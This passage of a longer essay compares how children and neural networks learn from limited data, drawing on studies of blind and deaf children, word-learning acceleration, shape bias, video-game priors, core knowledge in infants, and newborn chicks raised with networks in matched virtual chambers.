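*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reproduces an older estimate that vision supplies 10 million bits a second, touch 1 million, and hearing and smell 100,000 each. By these figures, a blind child misses about nine-tenths of all sensory input, and Byrnes puts the visual share even higher. If children can manage with so few words because of the quantity of sensory data they receive, blind children should need many times more language than sighted children.

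In *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) studied 40 children who were blind from birth and had no other diagnosis. The children were between 7 and 57 months old and could at most detect some light. Parents used a standard checklist to mark which words their child said, and the researchers compared the results with those of 6,574 sighted children. For example, if a blind child of 30 months said as many words as a typical sighted child of 25 months, the researchers recorded a delay of five months.

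The blind children's average delay was 7.2 months, and it was larger among older children. Individual children ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind, and about 19% were ahead of the typical sighted child. The blind and sighted children's vocabularies had similar proportions of nouns and verbs and of concrete and abstract words.

The blind children were 24 months old on average, and their 7.2-month delay put their vocabulary level with that of a sighted child of just under 17 months. At Frank's rate of 561,000 words a month, they had heard about 13.5 million words to reach the vocabulary a sighted child reaches with 9.4 million, or 1.4 times as many. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that removing nine-tenths of the sensory stream increases the amount of language a child needs by less than half, so a ratio of thousands between children and models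 needs some other explanation.

Campbell, Righter and colleagues examined whether parents of blind children talk more to make up for what their children can't see. They compared day-long recordings of 15 blind children and 15 sighted children matched for age, sex, siblings and mother's education. The two groups heard similar amounts of speech and took part in similar numbers of exchanges. The one clear difference was that blind children heard slightly more talk about past, future and imaginary events. With 15 children in each group, the comparison could miss a moderate difference, but not the many-fold increase that the sensory-data argument would require.

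Even the delay may have little to do with the volume of data. A blind baby cannot follow a parent's gaze or see what a parent is pointing at. Within weeks of birth, sighted babies start reaching for objects they see, but blind babies don't reach for objects they hear until about 8 to 12 months. So parents get fewer signs of what a blind baby is interested in, and fewer chances to name something while the baby is paying attention to it. The delay does not last into adulthood. Blind adults are fluent, and in some experiments they process words faster than sighted adults.

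### Learning "blue" without seeing it

Words about sight are the hardest for a blind child to learn, because the child can't touch or hear what a word like "blue" describes. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, matched 36 blind toddlers with 72 sighted children who had the same total vocabulary. They compared the children's use of ten highly visual words, including "see", "look" and "blue". After allowing for age and properties of the words, the odds that a child said one of these words were about seven times as high for sighted children. The groups did not differ on words about sound or on abstract words such as "tomorrow", so early on, seeing helps specifically with words about sight.

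Blind people catch up here as well. Campbell and colleagues review a study in which blind and sighted adults judged how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning, and gave almost identical answers. Blind adults link red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. *Consensus Paper*, a review of work on abstract concepts, reports that many blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what causes an object's colour. However, *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour serves no purpose.

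Campbell and colleagues suggest that this knowledge probably comes from language. The contexts in which people use colour words predict how both blind and sighted adults rate colours. A language model trained on text also has to learn about colour from what others say about it. Blind people do this with the amount of language a person normally encounters, so a model's lack of sight cannot by itself explain why it needs so much more.

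### Deaf and deafblind learners

Patel extends the argument to deaf people who rely on signing and reading. He thinks they take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent as anyone else. He is right about their intelligence, but the count is doubtful, because a deaf child with fluent signing parents sees language all day. Most deaf children have hearing parents, though, and many of these children at first get little language they can perceive.

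Campbell and colleagues compared 20 deaf children who had received cochlear implants, devices that give partial hearing, with 40 hearing children who had the same vocabulary size. The deaf children were much older, with an average age of 35 months compared with 24 for the hearing children. But they had had access to spoken language for about 21 months, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hearing children's 24. Many extra months of seeing, touching and moving about had not greatly reduced the time they needed with language. An implant gives a poorer signal than normal hearing, which could have hidden some benefit from the earlier experience.

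Deafblindness removes more sensory input than blindness alone, but the evidence comes mainly from individual cases. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn language at six when a teacher spelled words into her hand, and later graduated from college and wrote books. Her case shows that a person can reach a high level of language and thought mainly through touch, though she had 19 months of ordinary experience first and then a devoted private teacher. Few people are born deafblind, and many of those who are have other conditions too, so there is no group comparison like the one for blind toddlers.

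Vision is therefore not necessary for fluent language or normal intelligence, and a child needs far less than a billion bits a second. The case for dismissing sensory experience in general is much weaker. At the older estimate of 1 million bits a second, touch alone would give a child about 40% as many bits by age three as 23 trillion words of text contain. Blindness also changes the brain as well as the input it receives. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for difficult sentences.

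Blind and deafblind children still have their bodies, their families and whatever evolution gave them before birth. A blind toddler can squeeze a ball, throw it, hear it land and ask someone to bring it back. A language model in pretraining has none of this, and studies of blind children can't show how much it matters, because every child studied had it.

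## Do children learn fast because of what they have already learned?

Children learn words slowly at first. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank, who makes this comparison in a 2026 study of word learning, argues that children learn steadily more from each word they hear. If that improvement comes from earlier learning, it is unfair to compare a preschooler with a network that starts from random weights, and the difference in how much data they need is weaker evidence of a missing architectural feature than it seems.

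### Learning a word from one exposure

In 1978, Carey and Bartlett showed that three-year-olds can pick up a word in passing. Psychologists call this ability fast mapping, and it is a standard example of how little data children need. In the experiment, an adult asked each child for the "chromium" tray, which was olive green, rather than another tray in a familiar colour. Wojcik (2013) reports in *Remembering New Words* that 7 to 10 days later, 8 of the 19 children chose correctly from nine objects, where guessing would give about two successes. Ten weeks after that, the children heard the word twice more, and 10 of them passed another test about a week later. Spiegel and Halberda (2011) cite a 1997 experiment in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds* in which children remembered a new word a month after first meeting it.

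Two-year-olds are much better at working out what a new word refers to than at remembering it. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, showed children two familiar objects and a new one, and asked for the new one by an invented name such as "roke". According to Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, the children chose the new object 69% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When asked to find it among three equally unfamiliar objects five minutes later, they did no better than chance. They could remember a few names if the adult had also named the objects directly.

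Earlier tests had usually placed the newly named object among familiar ones, so a child who just liked new things would often have passed. Three-year-olds also forget new words. Wojcik describes an experiment by Vlach and Sandhofer in which about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word straight after hearing it, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. When the adult shook the object, repeated its name and had the child say it, just over 60% still knew the word a month later.

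Fast mapping also depends on what a child already knows. A two-year-old who hears "roke" and hands over the strange object has probably ruled out the other two because they already have names, which works only if the child knows those names. Kucker and Samuelson found that experience with the object also helps children remember its new name. They let some two-year-olds handle the new objects briefly before the naming game. Of the 13 children who then matched the name to the right object, 10 still remembered it five minutes later. Only 8 of 18 remembered without the early play, and 6 of 18 remembered when they had heard the invented words beforehand instead, the same rate as guessing. These groups were small, but handling the objects helped again in another group, where 10 of 14 children remembered.

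### Measuring the acceleration

In Frank's model, learning a word is like filling a bucket. Each time a child hears the word, a drop falls into the word's bucket, and the child begins to say the word when the bucket is full. Some words have bigger buckets. In the simplest version, called a pure accumulator, every drop is the same size, so hearing twice as much speech gives a child twice as much evidence. In Frank's version, the drops get bigger as the child gets older.

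The model works with log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a given child and word:

log-odds of saying the word = child's ability − word's difficulty

ability = baseline + κ × ln(age in months ÷ 18) + a constant for waking hours

The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. Total evidence grows in proportion to age raised to the power κ. When κ is 1, evidence builds up at a steady rate, and when κ is above 1, each new piece of evidence counts for more than the last.

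Suppose a child of 14 months has a 1% chance of saying "shoe", which is a log-odds of −4.6. By 28 months the child's age has doubled, so the model adds κ × ln 2, or κ × 0.69:

- With κ at 1, the log-odds rise by 0.7 to −3.9, and the chance of saying "shoe" is about 2%.
- With κ at 11, they rise by 7.6 to 3.0, and the chance is about 95%.

Frank fitted the model to checklists on which parents had marked the words their child said. The 1,841 children were between 8 and 36 months old and came from five datasets, three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists, because a single checklist cannot show a change of pace. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. When Frank fixed κ at 1 instead, the model had children learning the checklist words at ages from 5 months to 21 years, which is plainly wrong for words that toddlers say.

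To test whether language models also accelerate, Frank trained small GPT-2 models on 24 million words of transcribed speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For each checklist word, Frank tracked how the model's prediction penalty fell during training and fitted an S-shaped curve, whose steepness is on the same scale as κ. The values clustered around 1. Training repeats the same transcripts many times, whereas a child keeps hearing new speech, so Frank also trained 180 separate models on amounts ranging from half a million to 24 million words. These showed no acceleration either. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining avoidable penalty, regardless of the starting amount, which is consistent with scaling laws.

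When Frank applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's data, the children's values were still far above 1. This suggests that the contrast between children and models does not come from using different methods for each.

The measurements have other weaknesses. They rely on parents' reports, and a parent may miss a word or credit a child with one too early. They also record what children say, so κ combines growth in learning with growth in the ability to speak. A one-year-old may understand "shoe" for months before being able to say it, whereas a language model doesn't have to learn to pronounce words. The children's model uses age as a stand-in for the amount of speech heard, although much else changes as a child gets older. The model is supported only by fitting the data better than its rivals, since nobody has changed κ experimentally and measured the effect on a child's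 vocabulary.

### Growing up or learning to learn?

Frank considers two main explanations for why older children learn faster. Their brains may have matured, or what they have already learned may help them learn more, which is often called learning to learn. If maturation is responsible, children have a built-in schedule of changes that ordinary language models lack. But if children speed up by learning to learn, a network with a standard design might do the same, given suitable earlier experience.

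Memory improves early in life. Wojcik reviews a long series of experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. The babies learned to kick more, and the researchers returned later to see whether they still did. At two months babies remembered for a day, at three months for a week and at six months for two weeks. Older babies pressed a button to move a toy train, and by 18 months they remembered for 13 weeks. A child who hears a rare word once a month can combine what she learns each time only if she still remembers some of it a month later. The three-year-olds' forgetting suggests that what a word means is harder to remember than a mobile, but longer memories should still make scattered exposures more useful.

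Children also recognise familiar words faster as they grow, which leaves them more time to work out the rest of a sentence. The faster recognition could come from maturation, practice or both.

Learning to learn can take several forms. A child who knows "the dog is chasing the" can guess that the next word names something that can run away. A child who knows "cup" can work out that "saucer" means the other thing on the table. But such help does not necessarily make vocabulary growth accelerate. Frank cites a mathematical study by Mitchell and McMurray, who added a term to a pure accumulator so that words learned early made later ones easier. This changed the shape and timing of vocabulary growth, but growth accelerated only if the spread of easy and hard words already made it accelerate. An explanation based on earlier learning therefore has to show how that learning makes later exposures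 more valuable.

International adoption provides a natural experiment, because some children begin English at three or four, when their brains are more mature than a baby's. Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2012), in *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise*, followed adopted preschoolers and adopted infants for a year. Such preschoolers seem to lose their first language quickly, and they learn the new one much as babies do, from family talk during daily routines. Both groups began with single words, mostly nouns and social words such as "bye-bye", which suggests that immaturity is not what limits babies to single words. In both groups, vocabulary size predicted when a child began to use verbs, adjectives and longer utterances. The preschoolers were ahead only on some abstract words, including those about the past and future and about feelings.

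This result fits a view described in Coffey (2024), that a language is a puzzle that children of different ages solve in essentially the same way, because some pieces can only go in after others. Older children can still go through the same steps faster. Geren, Snedeker and Ax (2005) found that many adopted preschoolers reached the top of a standard vocabulary checklist 9 to 15 months after arriving. The checklist covers words that children typically say before 30 months, so these children needed perhaps a third to a half of the usual time.

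Frank's model allows a rough test of how much age contributes. Suppose that κ is 11 and that the drops grow only because a child gets older, whether through changes in the brain or through general knowledge of the world. A child who first hears English at 36 months should match the vocabulary of a 30-month-old native speaker after *x* months, where:

(36 + *x*)¹¹ − 36¹¹ = 30¹¹

The first prediction is about 0.4 months, or less than two weeks. If the drops grew only with knowledge of English, the older child would have no advantage and would need about 30 months. The observed time of 9 to 15 months is twenty to forty times the first prediction, while the second prediction is only two or three times the observed time.

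This calculation extends the model beyond the children Frank studied. Adopted children also go through an upheaval, and some checklist words are too rare to turn up within two weeks. But these complications seem unlikely to explain the gap between two weeks and nine months. A three-year-old also arrives with years of practice at speaking, so the ability to pronounce words cannot explain most of the acceleration either. Much of it seems to come from knowing more of the particular language, with maturation and general experience adding a smaller boost.

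### How naming objects teaches a toddler to notice shape

The shape bias is the best-studied example of learning to learn. A three-year-old who is shown a new object called a "dax" will usually give the name to other things of the same shape, even if they differ in colour and material. This is a good rule for English nouns, since a blue plastic cup and a white china cup have much the same shape. It greatly reduces the number of meanings a child has to consider.

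*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) proposes that children learn the rule in stages. A child first attaches names to particular objects, then notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, and finally concludes that things with the same name generally have the same shape. After that, the child may need only one example of a new object to tell what else its name covers.

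To test this, the researchers taught the rule to children who were too young to have it. Eight 17-month-olds came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with objects called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name applied to two objects with the same shape but different colours, sizes and materials. Eight other children had no training. In the eighth week, the trained children extended the four names to new objects of the same shape 88% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained children and the 33% expected from guessing. In the ninth week, when all the names and objects were new to both groups, the trained children chose by shape 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%.

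The training also appeared to help at home. Over eight weeks, parents of the trained children reported an average of 41.4 new object names, compared with 13.8 in the other group. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned, as one would expect if the trained children had learned a rule about objects.

Parents who brought a child in every week might have started naming more things at home. Smith and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, in which all 24 children attended similar sessions. One group had the original training, another played with the same objects but heard no names, and the third learned names based on colour or texture. Only the first group extended unfamiliar names to objects of the same shape, and its members learned object names faster outside the laboratory. Each group had only eight children, and the vocabulary counts again came from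 parents.

In a later study, however, infants who were taught to extend nouns by an object's function learned the rule but gained no more words at home than the control group (*Beyond the Shape of Things*). The control children already preferred shape, so they may have had an equally useful rule. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes evidence that attention to shape normally grows with the number of nouns a child knows. Researchers still dispute where such biases come from, and some attribute them to inborn constraints. The training experiments show that toddlers can learn the shape bias from a few objects, even if it ordinarily develops another way.

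Simple neural networks can also learn the shape bias. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained a small network to name artificial objects, each with its own pattern for shape, colour and texture. Before training, the network treated the three properties almost equally, matching new objects by shape 35% of the time. After repeated training on three examples of each of four categories, it matched them by shape 80% of the time. A network that worked from images needed more data, reaching 75% with six examples of each of eight categories. In their networks, as in toddlers, when the bias appeared predicted when word learning would speed up.

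Feinman and Lake's experiment shows that a standard network can learn a rule from very little data and then learn faster because of it, although the task was easier than a toddler's. Every category depended purely on shape, and in the first experiment the network received shape, colour and texture through separate sets of input units, so it did not have to discover that objects have shapes. Frank's GPT-2 models had no objects to look at and were trained only to predict text, so their lack of acceleration could come from the input and the task as easily as from the architecture. A trained model's in-context learning may also be a counterpart to the child's growing skill, although Frank notes that it usually appears only after training on far more text than a child hears.

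### What adults bring to a new video game

Adults, too, owe much of their speed on new tasks to what they already know. In 2018, programs that learned video games from scratch needed millions of actions for games that people could finish in minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much of the difference came from prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, collects a key and reaches a door. They made some versions that looked different but kept the same layout and rules, and others with different controls or physics. Each version had 120 new players, who were not told the goal.

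| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as spikes as ice cream | 6.1 minutes |
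| Platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes |

The most general assumptions mattered most. Players coped fairly well without knowing which block was the key, as long as they could see that something stood out and was worth visiting. When decoys covered every platform, players no longer knew where to look. When all the object cues were hidden, they died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original game. They wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

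Hiding the cues might have made the game harder for any learner by cluttering the screen. Dubey and colleagues therefore tested a reinforcement-learning program with a reward for curiosity on similar changes to a smaller game that it could solve. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference. The program slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then by a factor of nearly two. It is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen, so this change removed a regularity that both the program and people rely on.

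Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space nearby, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

The experiment does not show that prior knowledge explains the whole difference between people and programs. In a separate simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a ratio of more than 1,000. Hiding all the object cues in the larger game slowed people by a factor of about 11, but the two figures come from different games. Even the slowed players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and knew that games have goals, so the factor due to all prior knowledge could be much greater than 11. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish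 the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Programs have since come to learn much faster. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 beat the human baseline on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play, according to the essay that Byrnes was answering when he wrote about self-driving cars. The program planned and reused old experience, but it had none of an adult's knowledge of the world. It did very badly on some games with rare rewards and much to explore, scoring 100 in *Private Eye*, where people score around 70,000. Knowing what a key or a door is for should help most in those games. The program's success on the games it learned quickly shows that better algorithms can make up for some missing knowledge, even with little data.

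### Eighteen years before the first driving lesson

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours starts with far more knowledge than a newcomer to a platform game. The teenager can judge distances, read signs and guess that a ball rolling into the road may have a child running after it, and knows from years as a passenger how traffic moves. The essay compares the driving lessons to fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. Byrnes's imagined test already allows for those two decades, and he still expects every known algorithm to fail it.

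The amount of earlier experience a teenager has does not by itself explain why they need so much less driving practice than a self-driving system. An 18-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours. Driving a billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour takes about 33 million hours, over 300 times as long. So even if every waking hour counted as driving practice, the teenager would have had far less than a system trained on billions of miles. The comparison is rough, because many of those miles are uneventful and a company may want its cars to be safer than an ordinary driver.

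Earlier learning can explain why 30 hours of driving practice are enough, but not how a child turns 18 years of mostly unrelated experience into knowledge they can use to drive. That could depend on innate knowledge, on how children gather experience and learn from it, or on the size of their brains.

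## Are infants born knowing about objects and people?

Children may need less experience because they are born with some knowledge that evolved. A baby who expects objects to be solid and people to have goals has less to learn than a network that starts from random weights. This inborn knowledge could explain part of the data gap without any difference in architecture.

### Six systems of core knowledge

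The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, puts this view in its strongest form. She argues that children learn quickly and flexibly because they come equipped with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which cover:

- places, and their distances and directions from one another
- objects, which are solid and move along continuous paths
- agents, which make things happen and pursue goals efficiently
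- social beings, who share experiences and form lasting relationships
- number
- geometry

*Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) listed four systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and a possible fifth. Grammar is on neither list, and whether children have an inborn bias for it is a separate dispute.

According to Spelke, these systems work from birth, operate without conscious effort and stay in use throughout life. They represent properties that people can't see, such as the solidity of an object they haven't touched. Many other animals seem to share them.

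Some of Spelke's evidence comes from what children fail to do. She and Linda Hermer had 18-month-old toddlers watch someone hide an object in a rectangular room, then turned them round with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings. The toddlers searched the corners that matched the room's shape and ignored a brightly coloured wall that could have helped them pick the right one. Rats make the same mistake. Toddlers who had kept their bearings noticed and used landmarks. A specialised system that handles only distances and directions would ignore the wall's colour, but a general-purpose learner would have no obvious reason to.

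The best evidence that a system is inborn comes from newborns, who have had little time to learn. Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of syllables while showing them groups of objects. The babies looked longer at a group of 4 after sequences of 4 syllables, and at a group of 12 after sequences of 12. They failed when the choice was between 4 and 8, which babies can tell apart by six months. So a rough sense of number seems to be present at birth and to become more precise later.

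### A rod behind a block

In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke used looking time to test whether four-month-old babies see a partly hidden object as a single thing. They showed each baby a rod whose middle was hidden by a block, so that only the two ends showed, until the baby lost interest. Then they removed the block and showed either one complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new to them, so a baby who had assumed that the rod continued behind the block should look longer at the two pieces.

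When the rod had moved back and forth behind the block, babies looked longer at the two pieces than at the whole rod. When it had stayed still, they looked equally at both displays. Babies therefore seem to use shared movement to work out what belongs together. Later versions showed that babies respond to the rod's movement through space rather than across their field of view. When researchers moved the baby and the rod together, so that the rod stayed in the middle of the baby's view, the baby still treated it as one object.

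The rod experiment is good evidence against the sceptics' objection that looking time shows only that a baby notices a difference, which may be simple novelty. The baby had seen two separate ends with a block between them, so the broken rod looked more like the original display than the complete rod did. A baby reacting only to an unfamiliar appearance should have looked longer at the complete rod. Babies don't simply find broken rods more interesting either, because the preference disappeared when the rod had stayed still in the original display.

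The objection that the babies had already learned about objects is harder to answer. A four-month-old who is awake for nine hours a day has had about 1,000 hours to watch blankets, hands and bottles move as single units. Newborns do perceive a partly hidden rod as complete, but only if it moves in rapid jumps, appearing in one place and then another. So some of the ability is present at birth, and either experience or growth adds the rest.

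The evidence on people has the same weakness. In a well-known experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, babies of around six months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. Babies looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the other place for the same toy as before, as if they had understood what the person wanted. But babies that age have had half a year to watch people reach for things, so they may have learned this rather than been born knowing it.

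Early knowledge of objects is also limited. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-old babies a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen came down, the babies were no more surprised to see one object than two. They could tell the duck from the shoe, but did not conclude from the difference that there were two objects. Even if core knowledge gives children a head start, they still have to learn most of what there is to know about particular kinds of objects.

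### Starting knowledge for machines

In 2017, Brenden Lake and three other cognitive scientists proposed that machines need similar starting knowledge to learn as people do. They called it "start-up software" and named two parts of it, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. For example, a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game can use intuitive psychology to assume that the character is trying to gain some things and avoid others, and so quickly guess which things are good. Lake and his co-authors wanted this knowledge in place early, before a machine faced harder tasks, whether engineers built it in or the machine learned it, so their proposal does not depend on the knowledge being inborn.

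EMPA, a game-playing program from 2021, shows how much such knowledge can help. Its designers gave it concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, which it used to build a theory of each new game, test that theory and plan its moves. On a set of 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people, within minutes of play, while standard reinforcement learning needed far more practice. EMPA did have an advantage over people, because it received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, whereas people had to find the objects by looking.

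EMPA's success fits the earlier finding that adults play much worse when a game hides what its objects are. Neither result shows where people get their knowledge of objects and goals, because the adults tested had already had decades to learn it.

### Learning about objects from a child's video

If a network without inborn concepts can learn about objects from a child's visual experience, the case for inborn concepts is weaker. The strongest evidence of this kind is the Zero-shot World Model, a video network that Aw and colleagues released in April 2026. "Zero-shot" means it performs tasks without training on examples of them.

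The network fills in the second frame of a pair using the first frame, from 150 to 450 milliseconds earlier, and only 10% of the second, or about 100 small square patches. These patches are too little to show what the objects look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. The patches mainly provide information about how things have moved. The task therefore pushes the network to separate appearance from motion, although it isn't given the concept of an object.

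Once the network is trained, the researchers query it by making a small change to its input and seeing how its prediction changes. To find the outline of a cup, they take a single frame, shift one small patch of the cup to one side and have the network predict the next frame. If the network has learned that a cup moves as a whole, the rest of the cup also shifts in its prediction, while the table stays put. The researchers count whatever moves with the patch as part of the object. To judge depth, they give the network the views from two cameras side by side and measure how far each point shifts between them, since nearer things shift more.

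The 34 children who wore head cameras for the larger training set were between five months and five years old, and their 868 hours of video amount to about three months of a child's waking life. After training on this set, the results on three of the tests were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two points is further away | More than 90% correct, where guessing would give 50% |
| Outlining objects | About as good as networks trained on outlines drawn by people, but worse than the best of them |
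| What happens when a hand moves one or two objects | Close to 100% in almost every category |

The physics test covered questions such as whether an object holds together, what happens when its support moves, and whether a push passes from one object to another. The scoring was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The standard version of V-JEPA2, a video model trained on a large collection of other video, also scored close to 100%. A copy trained only on the children's footage did clearly worse, so the result depended on how the network learned from the footage as well as on the footage itself.

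Aw and colleagues then changed parts of their system and found that it needed both the prediction task and the method of querying. Hiding equal shares of both frames made performance much worse, even though the network received the same total amount of information. Replacing the small-change queries with a simpler way of reading the network also lowered the scores on motion, depth and outlines.

The model also learned from video in the order a child had lived through it. The researchers trained a version on the 132 hours from one child, going through the clips only once, from the youngest age to the oldest, and shuffling them only within short periods, such as a single day. This version did about as well as one trained on the same clips in random order. Networks often forget earlier material when they learn in sequence, so a child's experience may be easier to learn from than this forgetting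 would suggest.

The experiment supports the idea of inborn mechanisms more than inborn knowledge. The network began with no knowledge of objects and learned all its weights from video. Its designers supplied a general architecture, a prediction task and a few ways of querying the trained network. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have provided the queries as fixed brain circuits, or that children might learn them.

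A defender of core knowledge could reply that the queries contain some of the disputed knowledge. People wrote the instruction to shift one patch and group together whatever moves with it, and that instruction is close to a definition of an object. The babies in Kellman and Spelke's study behaved as though they followed much the same rule. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the rule is far simpler than a full set of beliefs about solidity, support and collisions. If only this rule is inborn, children learn most of what they know about objects.

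The experiment doesn't show that infants learn this way. The network gained most of its skill at judging depth after less than 5% of its training, or about four days' worth of waking video, whereas most babies begin to see depth by comparing the images from their two eyes between 10 and 20 weeks. The children in the footage were all older than the babies in the rod experiment, and most could probably crawl, walk or pick things up. Some parts of the network followed the hand when predicting how an object would move, but that is much less than understanding that a person wants something. The network also learned no words, unlike some other models trained on infants' video.

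The researchers also did not test object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Object permanence requires memory over many frames, and the network processes only two at a time.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers cannot control everything a human baby sees, but they can with chicks, which can walk on the day they hatch. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) draws on a study in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in plain white chambers. For a week, each chick saw a single virtual object swinging back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see moving and try to stay near it.

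In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks usually went to the object they knew, even when the new view was less similar, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object was. They had learned to recognise a three-dimensional object from a narrow range of views, without having seen any other object.

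Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine, moved a virtual agent through them and recorded what it would see. They used 10,000 of these images from each version of the chamber to train networks without labels. The first networks were convolutional, which are standard for images and apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Five training methods gave scores between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Transformers, which have no such built-in assumption about space, also matched or beat the chicks after training on images from the same chambers.

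Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already concluded that transformers need no more visual data than chicks do. They estimated that if a brain takes in ten images a second and a newborn sleeps half the time, a chick receives about 430,000 images on its first day. The networks used at most 80,000, or about four hours of a chick's life. However, that figure counts each image only once, and the transformers needed to go through the set 100 times.

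The test also gave the networks help that the chicks did not have. To measure what a network had learned, the researchers usually trained a simple classifier on top of it, using labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint. With this classifier, even an untrained 34-layer convolutional network scored 76.1%. Training added only about four points, so much of the trained network's success came from its architecture and the classifier. A 10-layer network is better evidence of learning, since the best training method raised its score from 60.1% to 88.9%. In a stricter test without labels, the convolutional network and three of the four transformers still distinguished the familiar object from the new one.

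Networks did much worse when they had to control their own movements. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) placed reinforcement-learning agents with an internal reward in virtual chambers like the chicks'. Like chicks, the agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks also recognised it from new ones. So a network can learn what a chick learns when given the right views, but these agents did not learn it when they had to gather the views themselves.

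Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, then asked what experience a network needs before it groups new objects by shape rather than colour. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour. After training on 80,000 views of a room with a single two-sided object, all but the smallest transformer grouped new objects by shape. To learn this, the transformers needed varied views that changed smoothly from one to the next. They failed to learn it when the researchers shuffled the images. When the virtual agent kept its head still or jumped from place to place, most only partly learned to use shape.

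The researchers then repeated the experiment with convolutional networks that had the same learning objective. These networks learned to use shape in nearly all the restricted conditions, though not when the images were shuffled. This is direct evidence that architecture, in the narrow sense, can reduce the experience a learner needs. But convolution is one of the oldest ideas in the field, so the result doesn't suggest that brains contain a kind of structure that engineers have yet to discover.

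The software in these shape experiments also randomly altered the colours of the training images or turned some of them grey. Without this, the transformers continued to group things by colour. When the researchers instead passed video through an artificial retina with colour only in a small central region, as in the human eye, all but the smallest transformer learned to use shape. Part of what evolution gives a newborn may therefore lie in the eye rather than the brain. The study shows that these ingredients are enough for a network to learn about shape, but animals might still learn about it in some other way.

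### When hidden objects move to the wrong place

Chicks also provide the strongest evidence for inborn content. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) describes eight chicks raised in a virtual room where nothing ever passed behind anything else. In the test, each chick's object moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object, hid it and carried it away, and seven of the eight still went to the right place.

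A second experiment tested whether experience could change what chicks expect of hidden objects. Four chicks grew up in a room where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the same screen. For another four, it always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. The chicks saw thousands of examples, and the second pattern was as regular as the first. A learner that adapted to what it saw should have gone to the opposite screen, but all four chicks raised with the teleporting object waited by the screen where the object had disappeared.

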